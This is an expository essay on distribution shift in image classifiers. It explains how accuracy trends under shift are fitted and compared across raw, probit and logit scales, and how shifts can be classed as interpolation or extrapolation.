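# Shift size and the slope of accuracy trends, from interpolation to extrapolation

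## Accuracy under distribution shift and the question of large shifts

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine learning model learns from and the data it later has to handle. A classifier that learned to recognise animals from a few forest cameras will usually be less accurate on pictures from a new camera with a different angle and lighting. This raises the questions of how much accuracy drops and whether models keep their ranking. If one classifier beats another on the familiar cameras, does it also do so on the new one, and by how much?

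Studying accuracy under distribution shift takes two numbers per model. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Shifted accuracy, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is the share of correct answers the same model gives on data from a different distribution.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, classifies distribution shifts by which part of the probability changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs X follow a new distribution while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, a new camera may take darker pictures, but a bobcat in them is still a bobcat. Under label shift, the class frequencies change while each class looks the same as before. Under concept shift, the rule from input to label changes,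 so an answer that used to be right can now be wrong. Covariate shift matters most for what follows. Because the correct rule does not change, a loss of accuracy means either that the new inputs are harder or that the model learned the rule only where it had data.

Suppose four animal classifiers have ID accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and score 45, 55, 65 and 75% on the new camera. On a scatter plot with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis, the four models fall on a straight line, 15 points below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. This line is the accuracy trend. Its slope, in percentage points, is 1, because shifted accuracy rises by one point for each point of ID accuracy. Its R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, is also 1. Real models also fall surprisingly close to a straight line.

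### The line in the data

Benjamin Recht and colleagues first found the linear trend in accuracy while checking whether years of reuse had led researchers to overfit to the test sets of two standard image benchmarks. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which holds tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, report that Recht and colleagues found no sign of overfitting, but that accuracies fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet one. Across 30 CIFAR-10 models and 66 ImageNet models, accuracy on the new test set was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original.

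A rebuilt test set is about as mild a shift as one can get, so the line might have been a quirk of near-copies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, went looking for it elsewhere. For each pair of datasets they trained many models independently on the first, scored every model on held-out data from both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale, which stretches the axis near 0 and 100%. The whole exercise took more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations. The models ran from nearest neighbours, kernel machines and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. These are some of the fits:

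| Training data | Shifted test set | What differs | R² (probit scale) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | A re-creation of the original by the same recipe | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Another benchmark built from ImageNet pictures | 0.995 | 456 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | A re-creation of the original | 0.996 | 219 |
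| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | FMoW-WILDS, 2016–2018 | Later years, scored on the worst region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |

The satellite row deserves the most attention because nobody built that shift to resemble the training data. The test images come from later years, when the ground has changed, and the score counts only the region where the model does worst, yet the line still explains 98% of the variation.

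Training choices move a model along the line without shifting the line itself. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, scored networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and retrained them on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. In each case the points fell on the same trend between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, with an R² of 0.99. A network trained on 1% of the data is far less accurate on both test sets than one trained on all of it, so it falls further down the same line. Logistic regression also falls on this line, well below the deep networks. They repeated the test on other shifts, including CINIC-10 and the satellite images, and again found that these choices did not shift the line.

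From this they conjectured that, for shifts like those in the table and models trained in the ordinary way on ID data alone, shifted accuracy stays within one percentage point of a fixed function of ID accuracy. The function has two free parameters, a slope and an offset, both on the probit scale. They described their experiments as evidence rather than proof, and they reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the shifted images. Models also departed from the linear trend under some noise corruptions and, in some cases, when they were pretrained on other data.

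The best-known numbers in this literature are R² values, which measure how closely the models fit the line but not how steep it is. This limitation matters a good deal for large shifts. Miller and colleagues' summary of their fits lists R² and the number of models, but no slopes. Later work has mostly done the same. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of shifts in tabular data, notes that researchers usually judge the validity and strength of the pattern by the R² of the fit.

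### Why distance bounds do not predict it

The older theory of learning across distributions gives no reason to expect a line. Its guarantees take the form

|ID accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D is the training distribution, D′ the shifted one, and d a measure of the distance between them. A bound of this kind limits the gap between a model's two accuracies and prescribes no trend across models. Say the distance is 0.3. A model with 90% ID accuracy may then land anywhere from 60% to 100% after the shift, and a model with 70% anywhere from 40% to 100%. The better model could win by 60 points or lose by 40. A rising line, a flat one and a falling one all fit inside the permitted band. Miller and colleagues make the point this way: such a bound can make shifted accuracy predictable only by forcing it to equal ID accuracy, whereas in their plots it is highly predictable and clearly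 different.

The bound also becomes uninformative for large shifts. Suppose the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If 40% of the shifted inputs fall where the training distribution assigns no probability, the distance is at least 0.4. If all of them do, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any outcome.

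Mania and Sra went further by using the fact that classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Among the 66 ImageNet models, the probability that the weaker of two models got an image right while the stronger got it wrong was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If that overlap holds, and if the two distributions are close in a sense that refers only to which models are right on which inputs, the accuracies must lie near a line. In their abstract, they write that a linear trend must occur "unless the size of the distribution shift is large." The permitted distance from the line grows with the shift, but the theorem does not imply that the line becomes flat.

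### A hypothesis in three premises

There is a natural guess about what happens when the shift does get large:

1. A shift can be classed as interpolation, where the shifted inputs lie inside the region that the training data cover, or as extrapolation, where some or all of them lie outside it.
2. Interpolation keeps the accuracy trend steep and tight.
3. Extrapolation flattens the trend, so that extra ID accuracy buys less and less shifted accuracy.

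Intuitively, when a shifted test set stays inside the region covered by the training data, it mostly reweights kinds of inputs the models were trained on, so a model that handles them better will continue to do so. Outside that region, the training data no longer determine how the model behaves, and ID accuracy measures performance on the wrong inputs. But this intuition doesn't quite imply a flat line, because models that the data no longer constrain could just as well scatter, as they did on Camelyon17.

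Shifts are hard to sort into interpolation and extrapolation, and the label "out-of-distribution" doesn't settle the matter. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined tests that hold out chemical or structural groups and found that many of the test sets lay within the region covered by the training data, as measured in the models' representations. Only a handful of hard tasks had a significant amount of data outside it. A single test set can also mix different kinds of shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied wildlife pictures from a camera location absent from training. Across models, in-distribution and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 on the whole shifted set, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of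 the set. This result calls for some suspicion because they had searched for such a subset, but they tested it on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation.

The fits of Miller and colleagues may support the premise that interpolation keeps the line steep and tight. However, they grouped their shifts by how the test set was made: re-creation, another benchmark, synthetic perturbation, or collection in the wild. Whether the STL-10 images lie inside the region that CIFAR-10 covers has to be measured separately. Until someone does this, a tight line on STL-10 supports the premise only if we assume that STL-10 is interpolation.

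Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) present an idea close to the claim that extrapolation flattens the trend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they describe the shapes that an earlier large study found in such scatter plots, including a rising line, which they label mild shift, and a horizontal line at low accuracy, which they label severe shift. They then order the shapes by the magnitude of the shift, though they call this ordering "rather informal". By magnitude they mean something related to how many features of the data become misleading, not whether the inputs leave the covered region. Their ordering also includes trends that slope downwards, so "flattens" may understate some of what happens.

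Theory can also point the other way, so the hypothesis could be wrong. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) analyses a simplified network whose first layer stays random. It derives a slope of at least 1 when the shift is hard and at most 1 when it is easy, so in this model a harder test set makes the line steeper.

### Three ways for a trend to get worse

Treating every disappointing scatter plot as the same finding causes much confusion. The four classifiers from the start show how these findings differ. Each row below after the starting trend changes only one property. All figures are invented, and slopes are in percentage points.

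| | A | B | C | D | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | | |
| Shifted accuracy, starting trend | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower line | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower slope | 57 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wider scatter | 50 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With a lower line, every model does worse but the ranking holds. This case has the largest average drop of the three, yet picking model D over model A still gains 30 points. With a lower slope, the average stays at 60% and the fit is perfect, but D beats A by only 6 points. With wider scatter, the trend is as steep as before but no longer reliable for choosing between particular models. D has the best ID accuracy but scores 10 points below C under shift.

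Real shifts tend to bring several of these at once, and R² cannot separate them. Adding the bottom row's scatter to the flat line lowers R² to about 0.04, because a flat line has almost no variation to explain. A reported R² near zero can therefore mean that the trend flattened, that the models scattered, or both. The range of models matters too. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation with shifted accuracy. Its models all had ID accuracies between 98 and 99%, which left very little variation to fit a slope to.

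### What a flat trend would cost

People use the line to choose models. Labelled data from the place of deployment are often scarce or missing, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that when the trend holds, one can pick the model with the highest ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues list the same use among the implications of their result, provided the trend holds for the shifts in question. The trend would also justify much ordinary research, since every gain on the familiar benchmark would bring a gain elsewhere without extra work.

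When the trend is flat, improving ID accuracy helps much less after the shift. Raising ID accuracy from 80% to 90% adds ten points after the shift if the slope is 1, but only two if it is 0.2. In the second case, a developer might do better to collect data from the new setting. Some evidence suggests that the ranking of models can also depend on the size of the shift. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to apply 14 kinds of change, such as snow or a new visual style, at five strengths each, and tested more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images. The order of the models changed with both the kind and the strength of the shift, so the best model under light snow may not be the best under heavy snow.

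## How the slope of an accuracy trend is measured

Comparing the slopes of two accuracy trends requires measuring both in the same way, but papers often measure them differently. Some fit the line to plain accuracies, while others transform both axes first. This choice can move a slope from well above 1 to below 1 even though the model scores are the same.

### Why researchers transform the axes

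The simplest choice is the raw scale, which plots accuracy in percentage points. A straight line on this scale can extend to impossible accuracies below 0% or above 100%. For example, a line with a slope of 1.5 that passes through 90% ID accuracy and 80% shifted accuracy reaches −10% shifted accuracy at 30% ID accuracy. No model can score that, so the real trend must bend somewhere above 30% ID accuracy.

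Two common transformations remove the limits at 0% and 100% by stretching the axis near both ends. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Both equal 0 at 50% accuracy, and they approach minus infinity at 0% and infinity at 100%. On the probit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. This seems reasonable, since the first step halves a model's errors, while the second removes one error in fifty.

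A straight line also fits the data better on the transformed axes. When Miller and colleagues plotted the same models on all three scales, R² for both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2 was 0.98 on the raw scale and rounded to 1.0 on the other two. The difference was easiest to see where the models spanned a wide range of accuracies. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found similar results for CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, with an R² of 0.981 on the raw scale, 0.996 with the probit and 0.998 with the logit. Because R² is high even on the raw scale, the bend in the raw trend is easy to overlook.

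The probit and the logit fit the data almost equally well, and researchers have not settled on one. Andreassen and colleagues chose the logit because it fitted slightly better. Miller and colleagues use the probit, as does *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024). The probit has some theoretical appeal, because simple models with normally distributed data produce an exactly straight line on the probit scale. Slopes from the two scales are not interchangeable, because the logit stretches the ends of the axis more.

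### One trend with several slopes

If a trend is a straight line on the probit scale with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, the probit of a model's shifted accuracy is 0.7 times the probit of its ID accuracy. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the ID probit is 1.28 and the shifted probit is 0.7 × 1.28 ≈ 0.90. Φ converts this back to a shifted accuracy of about 81.5%.

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Shifted accuracy | Raw slope from the row above |
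|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 0.93 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 1.20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 1.83 |

The slope of an accuracy trend depends on the scale of the axes. For example, four models that score between 95 and 99% could have a slope of 1.8 on raw axes, 0.7 on probit axes, and about 0.6 for a line through the end points on the logit scale, all of which would be correct. The raw slope means that each additional point of ID accuracy corresponds to almost two points after the shift, while the probit slope might make the same trend seem rather flat.

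There is a formula for the conversion. If m is the probit slope, b the intercept, z the probit of the ID accuracy and φ the standard normal density, the raw slope at that point is

m · φ(mz + b) / φ(z)

In this example, the raw slope is 0.7 at 50% ID accuracy and about 2.8 at 99%. It rises because one more percentage point of ID accuracy near 100% is a large step on the probit scale. The shifted accuracies are lower, where the scale is less stretched, so a step of the same size covers more percentage points.

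### Reading the slope of 1.7 for CIFAR-10.1

The best-known slope in this literature comes from the rebuilt test sets of Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Their main plots use raw accuracies, and the fitted lines are:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes run from 1.63 to 1.76 and from 1.07 to 1.19. Since both slopes exceed 1, better models lost fewer points. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of classifier fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Overfitting should have produced diminishing returns for later models, so this pattern is part of why Recht and colleagues saw no sign of it.

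That argument is sound, but the raw slope of 1.69 needs careful interpretation. The CIFAR-10 models all scored between 83 and 98% on the original test set, a range where the worked example also gave raw slopes above 1. The ImageNet models ranged from 21 to 83%. Recht and colleagues list the accuracies of seven CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models in their main results, which is enough for a rough probit fit. Andreassen and colleagues published logit slopes for the same two shifts, using nearly the same models plus a few weak ones.

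| Shift | Raw slope (Recht and colleagues) | Probit slope (rough fit to the listed models) | Logit slope (Andreassen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 1.11 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

On the raw scale, the CIFAR-10 trend is much steeper than the ImageNet trend, with a slope of 1.69 compared with 1.11. On the probit scale the two slopes are about equal, and on the logit scale the ImageNet trend is steeper. Most of the difference in raw slope therefore comes from where the models fall on the accuracy scale, rather than from a difference between the shifts.

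The logit fit agrees with the raw one over the range that Recht and colleagues measured. Its slope is 0.83 and its intercept is −0.47, so it predicts shifted accuracies of 73.3% and 95.0% at ID accuracies of 85.6% and 98.4%, a raw slope of 1.70. Between 50% and 60% ID accuracy, the same logit line has a raw slope of only 0.82, so someone who tested only weak classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 would have reported about half the slope for the same shift.

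*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, described a toy model in which the trend is truly straight on the raw scale. The test images come from two groups, every classifier's error rate on one group is the same multiple of its error rate on the other, and the new test set mixes the groups in different proportions. Each classifier's total error then grows by the same factor, which is the slope. The published accuracies do not quite fit this model. The best classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8, while that of the classifier with 85.6% accuracy rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, a factor of 1.9. The 2018 study presented the toy model only as an illustration, and the 2019 paper used one in which the trend is straight on the probit scale.

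### Slope, intercept, tightness and rank order

The intercept is the height of the line where the horizontal axis is 0. On the raw scale it is rarely useful, because it is the predicted shifted accuracy of a classifier with 0% ID accuracy, such as the −72.7% above. On the probit and logit scales, zero corresponds to 50%, so the intercept gives the shifted accuracy of a model with 50% ID accuracy. For the logit fit to CIFAR-10.1, that is 38%.

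Changing the intercept on a transformed scale also changes the raw slope. Here is the line with probit slope 0.7 again, between 80 and 90% ID accuracy, at three heights:

| Probit intercept | Shifted accuracy at 80% ID | Shifted accuracy at 90% ID | Raw slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.93 |
| −1 | 34.1% | 45.9% | 1.18 |
| −2 | 7.9% | 13.5% | 0.56 |

If a growing shift lowers the line on the probit scale without changing its slope, the raw slope first rises and then falls. This could mislead tests of the hypothesis that extrapolation flattens the trend. On a task with many classes, where 8% accuracy is far above chance, a study that measured raw slopes at increasing shift sizes could find flattening at the largest shift even though the probit slope stayed constant.

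Rank order is separate from the slope and from the tightness that R² measures. In the results of Recht and colleagues, the listed models moved by at most three places between the old and new test sets. The ranking is the same on every scale, because stretching an axis cannot change which of two models scores higher. For the same reason, a perfectly horizontal trend has a slope of 0 on all three scales, and a perfect straight line that rises on one scale rises on the others. The scale can affect comparisons that a study of shift size needs, such as whether a slope is below 1 or whether one trend is flatter than another.

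The scale also affects how robust an individual model appears. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a model's effective robustness as its shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the trend line predicts from its ID accuracy. One of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested uses Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks became dominant, and scores 35.1% on the original test set and 24.1% on the new one. Their raw line predicts 18.8% for this model, so it appears to be 5 points more robust than expected. The logit line of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 25.8%, so the model no longer appears unusually robust.

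### Floors and ceilings

A classifier that guesses at random among C classes gets 1/C of its answers right on any test set, which is 10% for CIFAR-10, 50% for a yes-or-no task and 0.5% for a test with 200 classes. The probit and logit transforms don't adjust for this chance level. The line with probit slope 0.7 and intercept 0 gives 18.5% shifted accuracy for a model with 10% ID accuracy, but on a ten-class task a model that guesses scores 10% on both test sets. So a trend that is straight on the probit scale at higher accuracies can bend near chance.

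ImageNet-A is an extreme case. Its creators collected pictures and kept only those that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, so the slope among them was close to zero. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because a single line would describe neither group well, Taori and colleagues fitted two separate lines.

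Weak models can also fall off the trend line on ordinary test sets. When Miller and colleagues added simple classifiers to the ImageNet plots, the line fitted to standard networks did not fit them on several test sets, including ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual poses and settings. For the satellite images, they dropped models below 10% ID accuracy to reduce noise, which is sensible but changes the accuracy range and therefore any raw slope.

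Miller and colleagues also point out that replacing a trained classifier's answers with random guesses on some fraction of inputs is an easy way to create models that leave the trend. As the fraction grows, the accuracies move along a straight line on the raw scale towards chance on both axes. One CIFAR-10 network listed by Recht and colleagues scores 95.9% on the original test set and 89.7% on the new one. Mixing random guesses into its answers gives a raw slope of 0.93. At 50% ID accuracy, the resulting model would score 47% after the shift, about 9 points above the logit trend. Such a model isn't useful in practice, but it shows that a slope depends on the set of models as well as on the shift.

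Label errors can lower the maximum measurable accuracy below 100%. If 5% of the labels in a shifted test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 95%, and the trend levels off as models approach that figure. Taori and colleagues restricted their natural shifts to test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, so that an ideal model would show no substantial drop. The transformed scales also amplify noise at high accuracies. On a test set of 2,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10.1, the sampling error of a 99% accuracy is about three times that of a 50% accuracy in probit units, although it is much smaller in percentage points.

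### Narrow ranges of ID accuracy

The uncertainty of a fitted slope depends on how far apart the models are on the horizontal axis. For a straight trend with independent scatter,

standard error of the slope ≈ s / (√n × SD)

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n the number of models, and SD the standard deviation of their ID accuracies. Suppose 30 models scatter by 2 points around a line with a raw slope of 0.7. If their ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.63 to 0.77. If the standard deviation is 1 point, it is about −0.05 to 1.45, which includes both a flat line and one twice as steep as the truth. Here a slope that does not differ significantly from zero is very weak evidence that the trend is flat.

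A narrow range of ID accuracies can also bias the slope towards zero, because each accuracy is an estimate. Suppose the true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around 95%, and each is measured on 10,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.2 points. If the errors were independent, the fitted slope would shrink by about a third on average. The real bias is smaller, though still towards zero, because the models are tested on the same images and share many of their mistakes. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the bias would be negligible.

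### What makes slopes comparable

To compare slopes across shifts, a reader needs five pieces of information from each study:

- Which scale did the authors use? A slope without its scale cannot be interpreted. Ideally they publish every model's two accuracies, since anyone can then refit the line on another scale.
- What range of ID accuracies do the models cover? Two raw slopes are comparable only over similar ranges, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet slopes above fail this test.
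- Which models went into the fit, and which ID test set did the authors use? Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to 78 standard models out of 204. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large set of captioned photographs. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models had the higher line. With accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures there instead, the ImageNet models mostly did.
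- What is the chance level, and how many models are close to it? Authors should also say whether they removed weak models and at what cutoff. Shi and colleagues, for instance, discarded models below 5% ImageNet accuracy.
- How uncertain is the slope? R² is no substitute for a confidence interval. It also helps to give the typical error of the line in percentage points, as Shi and colleagues do. Their fit for CIFAR-10.2 had an R² of 0.981 and still missed the shifted accuracy by 2.2 points on average.

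## When a test set lies inside the training distribution

Testing whether extrapolation flattens the accuracy trend requires first sorting shifts into interpolation and extrapolation, which is harder than fitting a line. The distinction has an exact statistical definition when a distribution's formula is known, but no one knows the formula for the distribution of bobcat pictures, and practical substitutes for the definition can disagree about the same test set.

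### Support, overlap and the density ratio

The support of a distribution is the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has a probability above zero (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). A shift is interpolation in the strict sense if the support of the shifted distribution lies within the support of the training distribution.

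Suppose we describe each picture by one number, its brightness, and the training pictures' brightness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The support of the training distribution is that interval. A shifted test set with values spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 lies inside it, and one with values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 lies half outside.

The density ratio also measures how well the training data cover each part of the test set. It is

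ρ(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p is the density of the training inputs at x and q the density of the shifted inputs. For the test set from 0.25 to 0.75, ρ is 2, because each brightness in that range is twice as common as in training. For the one from 0.5 to 1.5, ρ is 1 up to a brightness of 1 and infinite beyond it. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), a statistical study, uses the term B-bounded for a ratio that never exceeds B. With B = 1 there is no shift at all. The bound has a practical meaning, since any region that holds a tenth of the shifted inputs must hold at least a tenth divided by B of the training inputs. If B is 2 and there are 50,000 training pictures, that comes to about 2,500 pictures or more.

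Causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, has a similar condition called overlap. It requires every kind of person to have some chance of being in either group. Strict overlap keeps that chance at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, which *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows is equivalent to bounding the density ratio between the groups. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that overlap becomes less plausible as researchers record more about each person, because the treatment becomes easier to predict. The same should hold for pictures, since using more detail makes it easier to tell which camera took a picture. If we can always tell, the pictures from the two cameras do not overlap.

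The density ratio ρ can be unbounded even when the training and shifted inputs have the same support. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the shifted inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Both supports are the whole number line, but ρ(x) = e^(3x − 4.5), which is about 90 at x = 3, about 36,000 at x = 5, and grows without limit as x increases. The 2022 regression study also uses a weaker condition that limits only the average of ρ² over the training inputs. Here that average is e⁹, or about 8,100, so the weaker condition holds, though with a very large constant.

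### Why the first premise is hard to apply

If the shifted mean moves from 3 to 6, half of the shifted inputs lie above 6, a region that has about one billionth of the training distribution's probability. A training set of 50,000 inputs would almost certainly contain none above 6. This shift still counts as interpolation under the strict definition because the two distributions have the same support.

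Gaussian noise causes the same trouble in pictures. It adds an independent, normally distributed number to every pixel, so every possible picture gets some positive density. If the training pictures are clean, even the faintest noise probably puts the test pictures outside the support, since clean pictures occupy only a thin part of pixel space. If the training set includes faintly noisy pictures, its support is all of pixel space, and every test set lies inside it, even one of pure static. In both cases the strength of the test noise makes no difference, so strict support is useless for grading noise by severity.

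A training set is a finite sample. A region that holds 1/50,000 of the training distribution has a 37% chance of being empty in a sample of 50,000. Empty space between training images can therefore be a gap in the distribution or a region that the sample missed.

Whether a test point lies inside the training data also depends on the space used to represent the data. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) gives a small example with two neurons that respond to a position on a line, each with a bell-shaped response. There are two training positions, and the test positions lie between them, so on the line every test position is inside. If we instead plot each position by the two neurons' responses, the path from one training point to the other is curved. No test position then lies on the straight segment between the training points,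 so all of them are outside.

### Four working definitions

In practice, researchers use one of several proxies for the support of the training distribution. These proxies differ in hard cases, such as when the training cameras took pictures only on snowy days, snowless days and snowless nights, and the new camera takes pictures only on snowy nights.

| Working definition of "inside" | New picture of a familiar kind | Snowy night |
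|---|---|---|
| Test domain is a subset of the training domain | Inside | Outside |
| Within the convex hull of the training samples | Outside in pixel space | Outside |
| Within the training range of each separate factor | Inside | Inside |
| In a dense region of a learned feature space | Usually inside | Depends on the network |

Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) apply the subset definition to forecasting in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*. In one experiment, networks learned to continue sine curves and then had to continue the same curves shifted up by 1, which is clearly extrapolation. One network's error rose from 0.012 to 1.242. But a forecasting task has two domains, that of the observed data and that of the parameters of the system that generated them, and a test set can lie inside one and outside the other. Wang and colleagues simulated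 epidemics with transmission rates between 0.45 and 0.9 for training and between 0.3 and 0.45 for testing, then normalised all the series so that the data domains matched. The task was then interpolation in the data and extrapolation in the parameters. The same kind of network had an error of 4.14 on the new rates, compared with 1.12 on rates from the training range. Normalising may have matched only the range of values and not the shapes of the curves, in which case whole curves could still lie outside the training domain.

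These transmission rates are also an example of checking each factor's range separately. Ordinary data nearly always passes this check. A new sample from the same distribution as N training samples has at most a 2/(N + 1) chance of falling outside their range on a given factor. With ten factors and 50,000 training samples, the chance of falling outside any of the ranges is at most 0.04%. But a sample can pass the check even though the training data may lack its combination of factors, as with the snowy nights. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. The check also requires naming and measuring the factors, which is easy in a simulation and hard for photographs.

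Under the feature-space definition, a new picture lies inside the training distribution if a trained network gives it features close to those of training pictures. A network whose features capture the animal and ignore light and snow would place a snowy-night bobcat among the daytime bobcats. This may be the right result, since such a network should classify the picture correctly. However, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, notes that a model trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat. If the digit's features also lie among those of cats, this definition would put handwritten digits inside a dataset of animals and vehicles. The result also depends on the cutoff for "dense" and on the measure of distance between features.

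### The dispute over the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of samples contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull of the training examples and extrapolation as prediction outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the same definition and argues that almost every new sample lies outside the hull when the data is high-dimensional.

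A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training sample. With only two pixels, a new image has few ways to exceed the training images, but with thousands it has so many that almost every new image lies outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for samples drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new sample lies in the hull approaches 1 if the number of training samples N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is smaller.

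The theorem describes a limit, but it gives a sense of scale. By its formula, 50,000 samples are enough for about 42 dimensions and a million for about 51, while 100 dimensions require about 11 trillion samples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

Even if pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, test pictures can still fall outside the hull of the training set. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. In their tests on real pictures, the share of test pictures inside the hull became negligible well before they had used all the pixels. Learned features did not help much. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, 90% of ImageNet test pictures lay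 inside the hull when they used 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

Yousefzadeh had reported a similar result earlier that year. Every test picture in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lay outside the convex hull of its training set. The CIFAR-10 test pictures also lay outside the hull when represented by the 64 features that a trained ResNet computes just before classification. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

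None of these tests involved a distribution shift. If the hull defined interpolation, ordinary ID test sets would count as extrapolation, and so would the rebuilt test sets, on which the accuracy trend has a probit slope close to 1. That would make the hypothesis false from the start, so it is more sensible to conclude that hull membership in pixel space is the wrong way to classify shifts.

Bonnasse-Gahot accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to reduce the 128 activations of the last hidden layer to 8 or even 4 numbers. This barely changed classification accuracy, and in those few dimensions almost all test images lay inside the training hull. Better models needed fewer dimensions.

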